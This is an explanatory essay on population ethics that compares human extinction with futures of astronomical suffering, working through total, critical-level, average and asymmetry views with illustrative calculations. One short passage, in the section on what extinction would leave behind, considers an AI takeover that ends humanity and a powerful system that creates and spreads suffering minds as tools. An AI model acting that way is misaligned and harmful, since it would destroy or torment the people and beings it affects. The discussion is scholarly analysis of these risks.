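# How population ethics and discounting compare human extinction with astronomical suffering

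## What is compared, and on what scale

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting who will exist and how many people there will be. Most everyday moral questions take the people as given and ask how well off each will be, but human extinction would prevent all later human lives, good and bad. Judging how bad extinction would be therefore requires a view on the value of possible lives. It also requires a view on discounting, the practice of giving benefits and harms less weight the further in the future they occur. The same views affect how we judge a future in which humanity survives and there is suffering on a scale never seen on Earth. Which outcome would be worse, and by how much, affects whether people who care about the far future should work mainly on preventing extinction or mainly on preventing such suffering.

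Much of the modern discussion starts from three outcomes that the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared in *Reasons and Persons* (1984): peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit supposed that most people would see the larger gap between peace and the 99% war. He thought the gap between 99% and 100% was "very much greater", because the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years and civilization is only a few thousand years old. If that possible history lasted one day, the first five thousand years would take up less than half a second. Matthew Rendall of the University of Nottingham cites an estimate that the war that kills everyone would be "something like a million times worse" than the war that kills 99%.

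Parfit expected support from two very different groups. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness minus suffering, would point to the happiness that later generations would have enjoyed. Others see little value in the mere sum of happiness and care instead about science, art and progress towards a just world community. They would say that the highest achievements of these kinds still lie ahead.

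Both groups assume a good deal about the survivors. If the remaining 1% never rebuilt, and their descendants survived in small numbers until the planet became uninhabitable, the 99% war would already have destroyed most of what Parfit had in mind, and the gap between peace and that war might be the larger one. A long history also doesn't have to be a good one. As Andreas Mogensen recounts in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (2023), Parfit returned to this point in 2011 and said only that our descendants might make the future very good.

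### Three kinds of disaster

Extinction, in the sense that matters, is the fall of the human population to zero with no morally valuable successor. Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the worry must be about dying out early. She adds that the end of *Homo sapiens* as a biological species need not be a loss. Our descendants might evolve into something else, or beings we create might replace us, and little of value need disappear if they had the intelligence and capacity for feeling that make human lives matter.

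Existential catastrophe is a broader notion than extinction. Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), used the term "existential risk" for any risk whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. An existential catastrophe is therefore extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. Greaves's examples other than extinction include a nuclear war after which advanced civilization never re-emerges, a totalitarian regime that uses new technology to control the whole world permanently, and climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support.

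In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor objected that Bostrom's definition groups events that lead to vast suffering with events that only cause human extinction, although many people would rank the two very differently. They defined suffering risks, or s-risks, as a separate category, consisting of risks of events that would cause suffering in cosmically significant amounts, relative to the future suffering that people can expect to influence. A simpler threshold is enough for the comparison with extinction. Here, astronomical suffering means suffering far greater than all that has occurred on Earth so far, and a suffering risk is the risk of an event that would cause it.

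Existential catastrophes and suffering risks (s-risks) overlap only in part. Althaus and Gloor imagine a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals, to which 10²⁵ unhappy ones are added. The unhappy beings outnumber the present human population more than a thousand trillion times over, so the event that creates them realises an s-risk. But they make up only about one in ten billion of everyone alive, so humanity has lost hardly any of its potential. Althaus and Gloor grant that some potential is lost in a weak sense, since the unhappy beings could have been happy. If each unhappy being's misery is as intense as each happy being's happiness, the future as a whole is worse than nothing only for someone who thinks one unhappy being outweighs more than ten billion happy ones.

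| Possible future | Extinction | Existential catastrophe | Astronomical suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills everyone and no successor appears | Yes | Yes | No |
| A small population lives at subsistence level for good | No | Yes | No |
| A permanent regime keeps vast numbers in misery on many planets | No | Yes | Yes |
| 10²⁵ unhappy beings live among 10³⁵ happy ones | No | No | Yes |

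Evaluating extinction requires an alternative to compare it with. Mogensen proposes comparing histories that share the actual past and differ in whether humanity dies out at or before some chosen date. In the histories where humanity survives, it lasts past that date with whatever prospects it then has, but not necessarily forever.

Mogensen compares extinction with a history in which the thing that caused it never happened, so far as one can imagine it away. Otherwise, the nearest alternative may be one in which the same cause wipes humanity out slightly later, and extinction would seem almost no loss. Mogensen draws on an example from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, in which a young woman steps off the kerb and a bus kills her. Had she survived the impact, she would have died of her injuries within weeks, but nobody thinks this makes her death a small loss. The sensible comparison is with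 a life in which the bus never hit her. Applied to extinction, this approach also removes from the survival side many half-ruined futures in which the cause occurs but does not quite kill everyone.

### Welfare and its zero point

Philosophers usually begin with single lives when they value whole futures. Lifetime welfare is an index of how good a person's whole life is for that person. Greaves explains in *Population axiology*, an earlier survey of the field, that most writers assume ratios of differences on this scale are meaningful. Temperature in Celsius works the same way. A rise from 10 to 30 degrees is twice a rise from 10 to 20, but a day at 20 degrees is not twice as hot as a day at 10.

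That is enough for comparing gains and losses among a fixed set of people, but not for judging whether adding people makes the world better. The total view ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's lifetime welfare, so adding a life at +5 improves the world and adding one at −5 makes it worse. If we add 10 to every number on the scale, the same two lives are at 15 and 5, and both now seem to improve the world. The total view therefore needs a fixed zero, usually placed at the threshold at which a life becomes worth living.

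A scale for whole futures does not need a natural zero. In her work on existential catastrophe, Greaves takes the value of humanity's future to be the amount that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. This amount is the difference between two outcomes, so it stays the same wherever the zero is placed. Putting immediate, painless extinction at 0 is therefore a convention, like putting the freezing point of water at 0 degrees, and does not imply that extinction would be unimportant. A slow and painful extinction would lie somewhat below 0 because of the suffering involved in dying.

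### Gambles and "twice as bad"

Nobody knows how the future would go if humanity survived. Mogensen calls survival a kind of gamble, and the standard way to value a gamble is by its expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. For an event E, such as survival past a given date, and possible histories w,

EV(E) = Σ Pr(w | E) × V(w),

where Pr(w | E) is the probability of history w given that E happens and V(w) is the value of that history.

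Gambles also give a definite meaning to phrases such as "twice as bad". Suppose extinction has value 0, and someone who values gambles by their expected value thinks outcome A for certain is exactly as bad as a coin toss between outcome B and extinction. Then B is twice as bad as A for her. The same method measures how bad astronomical suffering is. Suppose she is indifferent between extinction and a gamble with a one in eleven chance of astronomical suffering and a ten in eleven chance of a good future. Then astronomical suffering is ten times as bad for her as the good future is good, because ten chances of +1 balance one chance of −10.

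Orthodox decision theory derives utilities from a person's preferences over gambles, so those preferences follow expected utility by construction. Someone who instead measures the badness of a future by adding up the welfare in it must separately decide whether a small chance of a huge negative total may count for more than its expected value. Mogensen stresses that the orthodox theory does not by itself require people to be risk-neutral about moral value. The calculations that follow assume risk neutrality.

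### An illustrative case

Suppose there are only three possible outcomes. Extinction has value 0, and a good future has value 1. A future of astronomical suffering, in which the misery far outweighs any good, has value −s, where s is the ratio of its badness to the good future's goodness. If humanity survives, astronomical suffering follows with probability q, and a good future follows otherwise. The numbers are illustrative, since real futures differ by degree and nobody has measured q or s.

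The expected value of survival is

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−s) = 1 − q − qs.

Extinction is worth 0, so survival is better only if 1 − q − qs is above 0, which rearranges to

s < (1 − q)/q.

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio. Survival is no better than extinction if astronomical suffering is at least this many times as bad as a good future is good. The ratio equals the odds of a good future against a terrible one, so when q is 1%, it is 0.99/0.01, or 99. An evaluator who sets s at 10 then values survival at 0.89, compared with 1 for a guaranteed good future. At s = 99 survival is worth 0, the same as extinction, and at s = 200 it is worth −1.01, which makes extinction the better prospect.

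| Chance q of astronomical suffering, given survival | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 999 |

Althaus and Gloor make much the same point in words. In their Center on Long-Term Risk essay, they liken reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets over the possible futures. They say the purchase is good by one's own values only if the expected ratio of future happiness to future suffering exceeds one's "normative exchange rate", the amount of happiness needed to counterbalance a given amount of suffering. The two conditions are the same once s is split into two factors. Suppose the terrible future contains k times as much suffering as the good future contains happiness, and each unit of suffering counts w times as much as a unit of happiness. Then s = k × w. The expected ratio of happiness to suffering is (1 − q)/(qk) and the exchange rate is w,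 so the ratio exceeds the exchange rate exactly when s < (1 − q)/q.

The case also exposes a difficulty in defining existential catastrophe. One definition Greaves considers counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction, perhaps 50% or 90%, of the expected value that immediate extinction would destroy. With q at 1% and s at 10, extinction destroys 0.89. An event that made astronomical suffering certain would destroy 10.89, about twelve times as much, and would therefore qualify. Once s passes 99, however, the expected value that extinction would destroy is negative. The threshold is then negative too, and even an event that changes nothing would meet the definition. Greaves acknowledges that definitions of this type pick out very bad events only if extinction is itself enormously bad. Bostrom's wording, which refers to lost potential, is safer for anyone still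 asking whether it is.

### What moves the result

Moral views mostly affect s. Giving suffering extra weight raises s directly. Giving less weight to the creation of happy lives also raises it, because the good future is the unit of the scale. If the good future's value is halved and the terrible future's stays the same, s doubles. If happy lives add no value, the scale has no unit unless the good future contains something else of value. Parfit discussed the view that the value of greater numbers of good lives has an upper limit while the badness of uncompensated suffering has none, and he rejected it because it leads to absurd conclusions. On such a view, s would grow with the size of the future.

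The probability q depends on who or what will control the future, what they will want, and what their technology will let them do. These are factual questions, so two people with identical values can still disagree about survival if one puts q at 0.1% and the other at 10%.

A higher yearly chance of extinction from later causes, a shorter habitable period or a smaller population would shrink both the good future and the terrible one. So would pure time preference, which gives welfare less weight only because it comes later. If everything shrinks by the same factor N, survival is worth N × (1 − q − qs). Its sign does not change, but the far future matters less relative to the interests of people now alive. If the misery would come much later than the happiness, however, discounting shrinks the misery more, and s might fall from 10 to 5.

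### What human extinction would leave behind

The value 0 stands for the world after human extinction, which would probably still contain wild animals. Mogensen notes that an engineered pandemic, which Toby Ord estimates makes up a fifth of all existential risk this century, would be unlikely to spread from humans to distantly related animals. Wild animals would go on living and suffering until a brighter sun boiled away the seas in one to two billion years. On a scale of differences, their lives affect the value of human survival only to the extent that humans would change them. Factory farming therefore counts against survival, and some writers hold that humans harm other species enough to make early human extinction good on balance, even if one simply adds up welfare.

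Machines that might outlast humanity further complicate giving extinction a value of zero. Greaves observes that an artificial intelligence takeover that ended humanity need not be an existential catastrophe if the machines had good lives, or if machines without feelings created large numbers of beings with good lives. Althaus and Gloor describe the opposite possibility, in which a powerful system with no concern for suffering creates feeling minds as tools for its goals and spreads them through space. That future would also have no humans, but its value in the illustrative case would be −s.

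## Total, critical-level and average theories

In the illustrative case, everything about the two futures went into one number, s, the badness of astronomical suffering relative to the goodness of a good future. To get that number from facts about lives, one needs a population axiology, a theory that ranks outcomes containing different people or different numbers of people. The simplest is the total view. For n lives with lifetime welfare u₁ to uₙ,

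V = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ = n × average welfare.

On the total view, each life with positive welfare improves the outcome by the full amount of that welfare, however many other people there are. An extinction that prevents a trillion lives at +10 is therefore a thousand times as great a loss as one that prevents a billion such lives. Suffering is subtracted from the same sum without extra weight, so a life at −10 cancels a life at +10. This makes s the amount of suffering in the terrible future divided by the amount of happiness in the good one. If the good future contains n lives at +10 and the terrible future contains n lives at −100, s is 10.

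### Bostrom's argument from the number of lives

On the total view, extinction is a very large loss because so many people could still live. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, give a cautious figure of 10¹⁷ future people, assuming ten billion alive at a time, each living for a century, over the next billion years on Earth. Bostrom's 2013 estimates are much higher. If humanity settled other star systems, he thought there could be at least 10³² human lives of a century each, or 10⁵² lives of similar length if the people were simulated on computers.

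Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in a preprint also titled *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, quote what Bostrom did with the largest figure. He gave it only a 1% chance of being correct and asked how much it would be worth to reduce existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point. His answer was a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives, or 10²⁰ lives. Multiplying his numbers out gives even more:

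10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ expected lives.

On these numbers, a minute reduction in the risk would justify almost any present sacrifice. But the total value of the future is the number of lives multiplied by their average welfare, so its size favours survival only if that average is positive, as Bostrom assumes. If the 10⁵² lives would have an average welfare of −1, a tiny increase in the chance of extinction would be enormously valuable by the same calculation.

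### The repugnant conclusion

The main objection to the total view is that it implies that enough lives barely worth living are better than a smaller number of excellent ones. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2021), in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, define it as the claim that for any population of people with very high welfare, there is a better population in which everyone has very low positive welfare, other things being equal. For example, ten billion lives at +100 have a total welfare of one trillion, while two trillion lives at +1 have a total of two trillion.

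Parfit imagined the low-quality lives as containing no suffering and no pleasures beyond muzak and potatoes. But they could instead contain ecstasies that only just outweigh their agonies. A future of such lives might count as good on the total view and still contain astronomical suffering. The total view also implies that a vast population whose lives are slightly bad can be worse than billions of people in torment, because two trillion lives at −1 have a lower total than ten billion lives at −100.

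Someone can reject the repugnant conclusion and still think extinction would be terrible, since the conclusion compares two populations whose lives are all worth living. Bostrom's argument, however, implies that a future of 10⁵² lives outweighs everything at stake today even if each life is barely worth living. People who find the repugnant conclusion absurd have reason to doubt that the number of lives alone can outweigh so much.

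Mogensen finds a present-day comparison of this kind. Populations of land vertebrate species have declined by an average of 28% over about forty years, and those of marine vertebrates by 22%. If wild animals have lives slightly worth living, human survival replaces a huge population at a very low level of welfare with a smaller one at a much higher level, which could be a net loss on the total view. If most wild animals have lives worse than nothing, their decline counts in favour of human survival. Mogensen leaves the question open, making no serious attempt to compare the two totals, and adds that only our descendants may be able to protect other species from the brightening Sun.

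One reply to the objection is to accept the repugnant conclusion, on the ground that the alternatives are no better. A series of impossibility theorems, many of them due to Gustaf Arrhenius, supports this reply. Arrhenius and colleagues explain that no axiology can satisfy all of certain sets of conditions that seem compelling one by one, so a theory that avoids the repugnant conclusion must violate some other compelling condition.

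Another reply keeps the total view but measures welfare by a pair of numbers (a, b), where a stands for higher goods, such as autonomy or scientific understanding, and b for lower pleasures. Mogensen describes this proposal, which Teruji Thomas and Jacob Nebel have revived. The pairs add up in the ordinary way, but any advantage in a beats any advantage in b. A population of lives at (100, 0) is then better than any number of lives at (0, 1), so the repugnant conclusion no longer follows. The good lives also can't be outweighed by any number of lives at (0, −1). If broiler chickens have lives only slightly worse than nothing, raising nine billion of them a year, about the number raised in the United States in 2007, would not make human survival bad. The drawback is that s no longer has a single value, because misery can cancel the good future if it pushes a below zero but not if it lowers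 only b.

Arrhenius and colleagues, who had climate policy in mind, also suggest that the theorems may matter less in practice, because the proofs require populations with no upper limit on size. Within the limited range of populations that a policy could bring about, some axiologies satisfy versions of all the conditions, including avoidance of the repugnant conclusion. This argument helps less with extinction, where the possible populations range from zero to Bostrom's 10⁵².

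### Critical levels

A more common way to avoid the repugnant conclusion is to require more of a life before its addition counts as an improvement. A critical-level theory subtracts a fixed amount c from each person's welfare before adding:

V = (u₁ − c) + (u₂ − c) + … + (uₙ − c) = n × (average welfare − c).

The number c is the critical level, the lifetime welfare above which adding a life makes the outcome better. The total view is the case where c is 0. If c is 2, the two trillion lives at +1 make the world worse, and no number of such lives would be better than the ten billion at +100.

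A positive critical level also makes a bad life subtract more value than an equally good life adds. With c at 2, a life at +5 adds 3 and a life at −5 subtracts 7. Adding one of each leaves the world 4 points worse, although their welfare sums to zero. Mogensen compares this with a weak form of the procreation asymmetry, the idea that creating miserable lives is bad but creating happy ones is not good. The resemblance is partial, because a positive critical level also makes it bad to add people who are mildly happy.

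The last point can make survival worse than extinction even if no one is miserable. On the total view, a future of 10¹⁷ people, all at +1, is worth 10¹⁷ more than extinction. With c at 2, it is worth 10¹⁷ less, and every further generation at the same level increases the loss. It is even worse than a future with a tenth as many people, all at −5, which is worth 7 × 10¹⁶ less than extinction. This is an example of what Arrhenius calls the sadistic conclusion, that it can be better to add people with negative welfare than people with positive welfare. Many philosophers find it harder to accept than the repugnant conclusion.

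Mogensen applies the theory to a future described by the economist Robin Hanson, in which computer copies of human minds do most of the work in the economy. Many of these copies would be "spurs", made for a single task and ended within minutes or hours. A spur might be content throughout its life, but such a short life can hold very little welfare. If c is high enough to block the repugnant conclusion, a spur's lifetime welfare almost certainly falls below it. An economy that created spurs in vast numbers would then be a moral catastrophe, although it could be excellent on the total view.

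Some defenders of critical levels instead want to give weight to long, unified lives. With c at 2, one life at 10 contributes 8, while two lives half as long at 5 each contribute 6. The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson therefore suggested a lower critical level for species whose members have less sense of their own past and future, down to zero for those that live only in the present. But if ants have a critical level of zero and humans have a positive one, enough ants with lives barely worth living are better than any given human population, which is another form of the repugnant conclusion. Mogensen concludes that anyone who adopts a critical level to avoid that conclusion has good reason to apply the same level to all species. Most animals would then make the world worse by existing, even if their lives are mildly pleasant, so the destruction of wildlife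 would hardly count against human survival.

### Averages and variable value

On the average view, an outcome is as good as the average welfare of everyone who ever lives in it:

V = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n.

Philosophers often discuss the average view but seldom hold it, though the economist John Harsanyi did. It avoids the repugnant conclusion, because a population at welfare +1 has a lower average than one at +100, however large it is. It also seems to remove the special importance of survival. Tarsney and Thomas imagine ten billion people, all at welfare 1. Raising all of them to 2 brings the average to 2. Creating new people at 1.5 instead would leave the average below 1.5, even if there were 10⁵² of them. On the total view, creating about seven billion such people would be better than raising everyone to 2.

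A similar limit applies to suffering. No number of lives at −100 can pull the average below −100, and once they greatly outnumber all other lives, adding another trillion barely changes the average.

The average view has its own version of the sadistic conclusion. Suppose 1,000 people live at +100. Adding ten people at −10 lowers the average to 98.9, while adding 1,000 people at +1 lowers it to 50.5, so on this view it would be better to create the ten who suffer. Where most lives are already terrible, the average view also implies that creating more terrible lives is an improvement, provided they are slightly less terrible than the rest. Parfit discussed such a case, which he called Hell Three, and most population ethicists think the result absurd. The public may be less sure. When Mogensen and several colleagues asked people to compare concrete populations, respondents tended to favour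 adding people with negative welfare if this raised the average. They were mildly opposed when asked about the idea in the abstract, with a mean answer of 3.31 on a scale where 1 was very bad and 4 was neutral.

Variable-value theories are a compromise between the total and average views. They multiply average welfare by a function of population size,

V = g(n) × average welfare,

where g rises with n but flattens out towards a ceiling. While the population is small, g can be almost a straight line, and the theory behaves like the total view. Once g is nearly flat, extra people matter only through their effect on the average.

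### Large worlds

All of this changes if the lives at stake are a small part of a much larger population. Tarsney and Thomas call a theory additive if the value of an outcome is a sum of separate contributions, one from each life. The total view and critical-level theories are additive, but average and variable-value theories are not, because what a new life contributes depends on how well off everyone else is. That includes the background population, meaning all the lives that will have existed whatever we choose, such as those of past people and animals.

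Take a background of 1,000 lives at welfare 2, with a total of 2,000. Adding ten lives at +5 brings the total to 2,050 and the average to 2,050/1,010, a rise of 30/1,010. If the ten lives are at −5 instead, the average becomes 1,950/1,010, a fall of 70/1,010. The denominator is the same in both cases, so the ten good lives count as +30 and the ten bad lives as −70. These are exactly the values that a critical-level theory with c at 2 would give them. In general, adding n lives with average welfare x to a background of N lives with average welfare z changes the overall average by

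n(x − z)/(n + N).

The numerator is the critical-level value of the new lives, with the background average z in the role of the critical level.

When the additions differ in size, the match is only approximate and depends on N. On a critical-level theory, adding 10,000 lives at +5 is 1,000 times as good as adding ten. On the average view, it is only about 92 times as good against a background of 1,000 lives at welfare 2, but 999 times as good against a background of ten million such lives. With a large enough background population, the average view is almost as sensitive to the number of lives added as an additive theory.

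Tarsney and Thomas prove this for average and variable-value theories in general. They also derive how large the background population must be for the average view to be certain to rank two given additions as the critical-level theory does. Variable-value theories have no general threshold, because g can stay close to a straight line up to an arbitrarily large population size. Tarsney and Thomas obtain similar results for several egalitarian theories, which come to behave like additive theories that give priority to the worse off.

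The real background population is certainly large. About 10¹¹ humans have ever lived. If 10¹¹ wild mammals were alive at any given time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and one in ten died each year, then 6.6 × 10¹⁷ wild mammals have lived since. A similar calculation for all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10²⁰. These estimates exceed the 10¹⁷ people who might still live on Earth, but are far below Bostrom's 10⁵². Only life elsewhere could outnumber a future population that large. The universe appears to be at least a hundred times larger than the part we could ever reach, so if civilizations arise in many places, at least 99% of them should be out of our reach and therefore part of the background. Tarsney and Thomas describe this possibility as entirely speculative.

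A background population smaller than the future population can still make a great difference. In the preprint, Tarsney and Thomas assumed a background population with an average welfare of 0. They compared the value of saving a future of 10¹⁷ people at welfare 2 with that of raising the welfare of ten billion present people from 1 to 1.5.

| Background population | Value of saving the future, relative to improving present lives (average view) |
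|---|---|
| None | About 2 times |
| 10¹³ | About 4,000 times |
| 10²⁰ | About 40 million times |

The total view also gives 40 million in this example. The calculation compares outcomes that are certain. Tarsney and Thomas warn that people who hold non-additive theories may have good reason not to value gambles by their expected average, so showing how bad extinction is doesn't, without further argument, show how important it is to reduce its risk.

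### Ways to resist the result

Someone attracted to the average view because it gives less importance to numbers can try to shrink the background population, for example by counting simple animals as less than one individual each. The philosopher Shelly Kagan has suggested a weight of 1/50 for a mouse, which would leave the mammals equivalent to about 10¹⁶ individuals. Weighting by both lifespan and the number of neurons in the cortex reduces them to about 10¹³. That is still a thousand times the number of people alive today, and the table shows how much difference a background of that size makes. But it is far smaller than the future population in question, so the average view would then give survival much less importance than the critical-level theory does.

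A more radical way is to leave out everyone whom our actions cannot affect. This would explain why the welfare of ancient Egyptians seems irrelevant to what we should do now. Tarsney and Thomas object that it gives up the aim of making the world as a whole better, and that it puts people with identical values in conflict. In their example (names added), Ann must create either one life at 0, which will end before Bob chooses, or one life at −1, which will come afterwards. Bob will then create either three lives at 5 or one life at 6. Each of them averages only over lives still to come. If Ann creates the life at 0, Bob will ignore it and choose the single life at 6, for an average of 3 from Ann's position. If she creates the life at −1, Bob will choose the three lives at 5 to dilute it, for an average of 3.5. So Ann creates the life at −1, although both would have preferred the life at 0 followed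 by the three lives at 5.

In practice, the more serious difficulty is that nobody knows the average welfare of the background population, which takes the place of the critical level. If small wild animals make up most of that population, the average is probably close to zero, and it may well be negative because most of them die very young. If advanced civilizations elsewhere make up most of it, the average could be anything, and a very high average would make even a happy human future count as a loss.

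A negative background average has the opposite effect. If a large background population averages −2, adding lives at −1 raises the average and so counts as an improvement. Mogensen observes that human survival could therefore be desirable even if future lives were on average not worth living. The average view also loses much of its original appeal. If the background average is zero or lower, then for any group of excellent lives, it would be better to add some larger group of lives barely worth living instead, provided the background population is large enough. Tarsney and Thomas call this "repugnant addition".

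### What the theories do to s

Suppose again that the good future contains n lives at +10 and the terrible future n lives at −100. A critical level of c changes s from 10 to (100 + c)/(10 − c). A critical level of 2 raises s only to 12.75, but s grows faster as c approaches 10, the welfare of the good lives. With q at 1%, the break-even ratio is 99, and s passes it when c is about 8.9. At a critical level of 10, the good future has zero value. Above 10, it has negative value, so extinction is better even if there is no chance of astronomical suffering.

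On the average view, the size of the background affects s only when the two futures differ in population, because otherwise the denominator n + N is the same for both. In the last column of the table, the terrible future contains ten times as many people, still at −100.

| Theory | s, equal populations | s, terrible future ten times as populous |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | 10 | 100 |
| Critical level of 2 | 12.75 | 127.5 |
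| Critical level of 9 | 109 | 1,090 |
| Average view, negligible background averaging 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Average view, vast background averaging 0 | 10 | Nearly 100 |
| Average view, vast background averaging −2 | About 8.2 | About 82 |
| Variable value, negligible background averaging 0 | 10 | Between 10 and 100 |

If we value gambles by their expected average, the average view can therefore support either survival or extinction when the terrible future is the larger one. With a background average of 0 and q at 1%, survival is better until the background is about 890 times the population of the good future. Beyond that point, s exceeds 99 and extinction is better, as on the total view. For variable-value theories with a negligible background, s is close to 100 if g is almost linear at these population sizes, and close to 10 if g has flattened out.

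## Whether preventing happy lives is a loss

On the total view, most of what extinction destroys is the happiness of people who would otherwise have been born. Many people doubt that this is a loss. They think it would be wrong to have a child who is certain to live in misery, but they see nothing wrong in not having a child who would be happy. The procreation asymmetry is the corresponding claim about value that, other things being equal, adding a miserable life makes an outcome worse, but adding a happy life does not make it better. Under the principle of neutrality, adding a happy life makes an outcome neither better nor worse.

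Teruji Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, compares a future of 10²⁰ flourishing lives with one in which nobody else is ever born. On the total view, even a tiny chance of getting the first instead of the second would justify enormous sacrifices today. On the asymmetry, someone choosing directly between the two futures could permissibly pick either. In a talk on the paper, Thomas gives the usual rationale that people we create to live in misery have a complaint against us, but if we decline to create people who would have been happy, nobody exists to complain.

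### Holtug's argument for extinction

The asymmetry seems to make humanity's survival bad, not just unimportant. Mogensen discusses an argument by the philosopher Nils Holtug, who imagined that the last few people on Earth could either continue the human race or have no children. Of the billions of people who could descend from them, a few would surely be miserable. Under the asymmetry, that misery would count against continuing the human race and the happiness of all the others would count for nothing, so it would be better to let humanity die out.

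Suppose 10¹⁷ people will live in the future, one in a million of them at −10 and the rest at +10. On the total view, their lives are worth nearly 10¹⁸. If only the miserable lives count, they are worth −10¹², and making the happy people happier would not change this. On this second view, survival in the illustrative case would be worse than extinction even if q were zero, because a good future also contains some miserable people. Negative utilitarianism, which counts only suffering, reaches a similar conclusion, but the asymmetry disregards suffering within lives that are happy on the whole.

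### How neutral lives absorb harms

Holtug's argument assumes that a bad thing and a neutral thing together make a bad thing. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, calls this the decomposition principle. Mogensen argues that anyone who accepts the asymmetry has strong reason to deny this principle, even though it sounds hard to deny. His argument builds on cases by John Broome. Below, (5) is a world with one person at welfare 5, and (5, 1) is a world with that person at 5 and a second person at 1.

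Suppose "neutral" means that a world with an extra happy person is exactly as good as the world without that person. Then, if each number is one person's wellbeing, (5, 5) and (5, 6) are both exactly as good as (5), so they are equally good. But the same two people exist in both, and one of them is better off in (5, 6), so (5, 6) must be better.

Neutrality therefore has to mean that the larger world is neither better nor worse than the smaller one, nor exactly as good. Similarly, someone may be unable to rank either a career in law or a career in music above the other. A slightly higher salary would improve the legal career, but it may still not be better than the musical one.

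This reading constrains how we can rank three worlds: (5), (5, 1) and (4, 4). The same two people exist in (5, 1) and (4, 4), but (4, 4) has a higher total and shares it equally, so it is plausibly better. If (5) were better than (4, 4), it would also be better than (5, 1), so adding a person at 1 would have made the world worse. Neutrality rules this out, so (4, 4) is not worse than (5). Yet (4, 4) differs from (5) in only two ways: the first person has lost a unit of welfare, which is bad, and a second person has a life worth living, which is neutral. Broome called this kind of neutrality "greedy", because adding something neutral can prevent a harm from making the world worse.

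A similar case, which Mogensen takes from Tomi Francis, applies directly to Holtug's argument. It again starts from (5), and compares (5, 1, 1) with (5, −1, 5). The second person loses 2 and the third gains 4, so (5, −1, 5) is plausibly better than (5, 1, 1). By neutrality, (5, 1, 1) is not worse than (5), so (5, −1, 5) is not worse than (5) either, even though one of the two added people has a life not worth living.

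If we compare worlds containing the same people by their total welfare, this argument works for any group of new people whose total is positive, because we can always describe a world in which those people all have lives very slightly worth living and their total is lower. A future with 10²⁵ unhappy beings and 10³⁵ beings who are as happy as the others are unhappy therefore need not be worse than extinction. If the added misery exceeds the added happiness, no such comparison is available, so the argument cannot show that a future of n lives at −100 is no worse than extinction.

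Broome took the same cases as a reason to give up neutrality. He found the decomposition principle compelling, and he thought greedy neutrality was useless to the people who had wanted neutrality. They had hoped to ignore effects on population size when deciding what to do, but they can't ignore additions that cancel other benefits and harms. Rejecting neutrality did not make him confident about extinction. *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction* (Da Silva 2015) quotes him as saying that even if we knew for certain that the absence of so many people was a bad thing, we would still have "no idea how bad".

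Frick at first gave up the decomposition principle, but he has since tried to avoid the result by making the ranking of outcomes depend on which are available. He now holds that (5) is better than (4, 4) when the choice is only between those two, because everyone in (4, 4) is worse off than the one person in (5). Mogensen replies that the three worlds might come about naturally, without anyone choosing, and that it is hard to see why (4, 4) should be worse than (5) only when the outcome is up to us.

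### How they absorb goods

The asymmetry thus does not show that extinction would be better. But it can't easily support survival either, because adding neutral lives can cancel out benefits to other people as well as harms. Compare the populations (5), (6, 1) and (5, 5), where each number is one person's welfare. (5, 5) is better than (6, 1) because the same two people exist in both, and (5, 5) has a higher total, shared equally. By neutrality, (5, 5) is not better than (5), so (6, 1) isn't better than (5) either. Yet in (6, 1) the first person is one unit better off than in (5), and the second person has a life worth living.

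If adding happy people is neutral, it can offset a benefit to someone who exists anyway, and adding more people can offset a larger benefit. Suppose one person rises from 5 to 4,000 and a thousand new people live at 1, for a total of 5,000. It would be better if all 1,001 people lived at 5, because the total would be 5,005 and shared equally. But that world is not better than the original, with one person at 5, since it only adds happy people. So even a gain of 3,995 for the first person does not make the larger world better than the original.

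This is awkward for people who accept the asymmetry but want to defend survival on other grounds, such as its benefits to people now alive. Survival would also add a vast number of new lives, which may cancel out those benefits. It would then be neither better nor worse than extinction, even if every future life were well worth living.

### Benatar's argument

David Benatar, in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), argues that coming into existence is always a harm. He applies an asymmetry like the one about procreation to the pains and pleasures within a single life. In his view, the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. Suppose Csaba could live for two periods, first a blissful one with welfare 5, then a mildly painful one with welfare −1. Compared with never existing, the pain would count against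 this life and the bliss would not count in its favor, so Benatar concludes that the life would be worse for Csaba overall. Since every actual life contains some suffering, he thinks it would be better if there were no more conscious life.

The inference relies on the decomposition principle again, and Mogensen uses one of Benatar's concessions against it. Benatar allows that a life with no suffering, such as a life at 1 in both periods, would be neither a harm nor a benefit. A life at 5 and then −1 is surely better for Csaba than that painless life, because the greater pleasure in the first period more than makes up for the pain in the second. If the painless life is no worse than never existing, the better life can't be worse either. To avoid this conclusion, Benatar would have to deny that it is ever worth going through pain at one time for greater happiness at another.

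Mogensen objects only to the step from Benatar's premises about pleasure and pain to his conclusion. The objection also does not apply to lives in which pain predominates.

### Uncertain prospects

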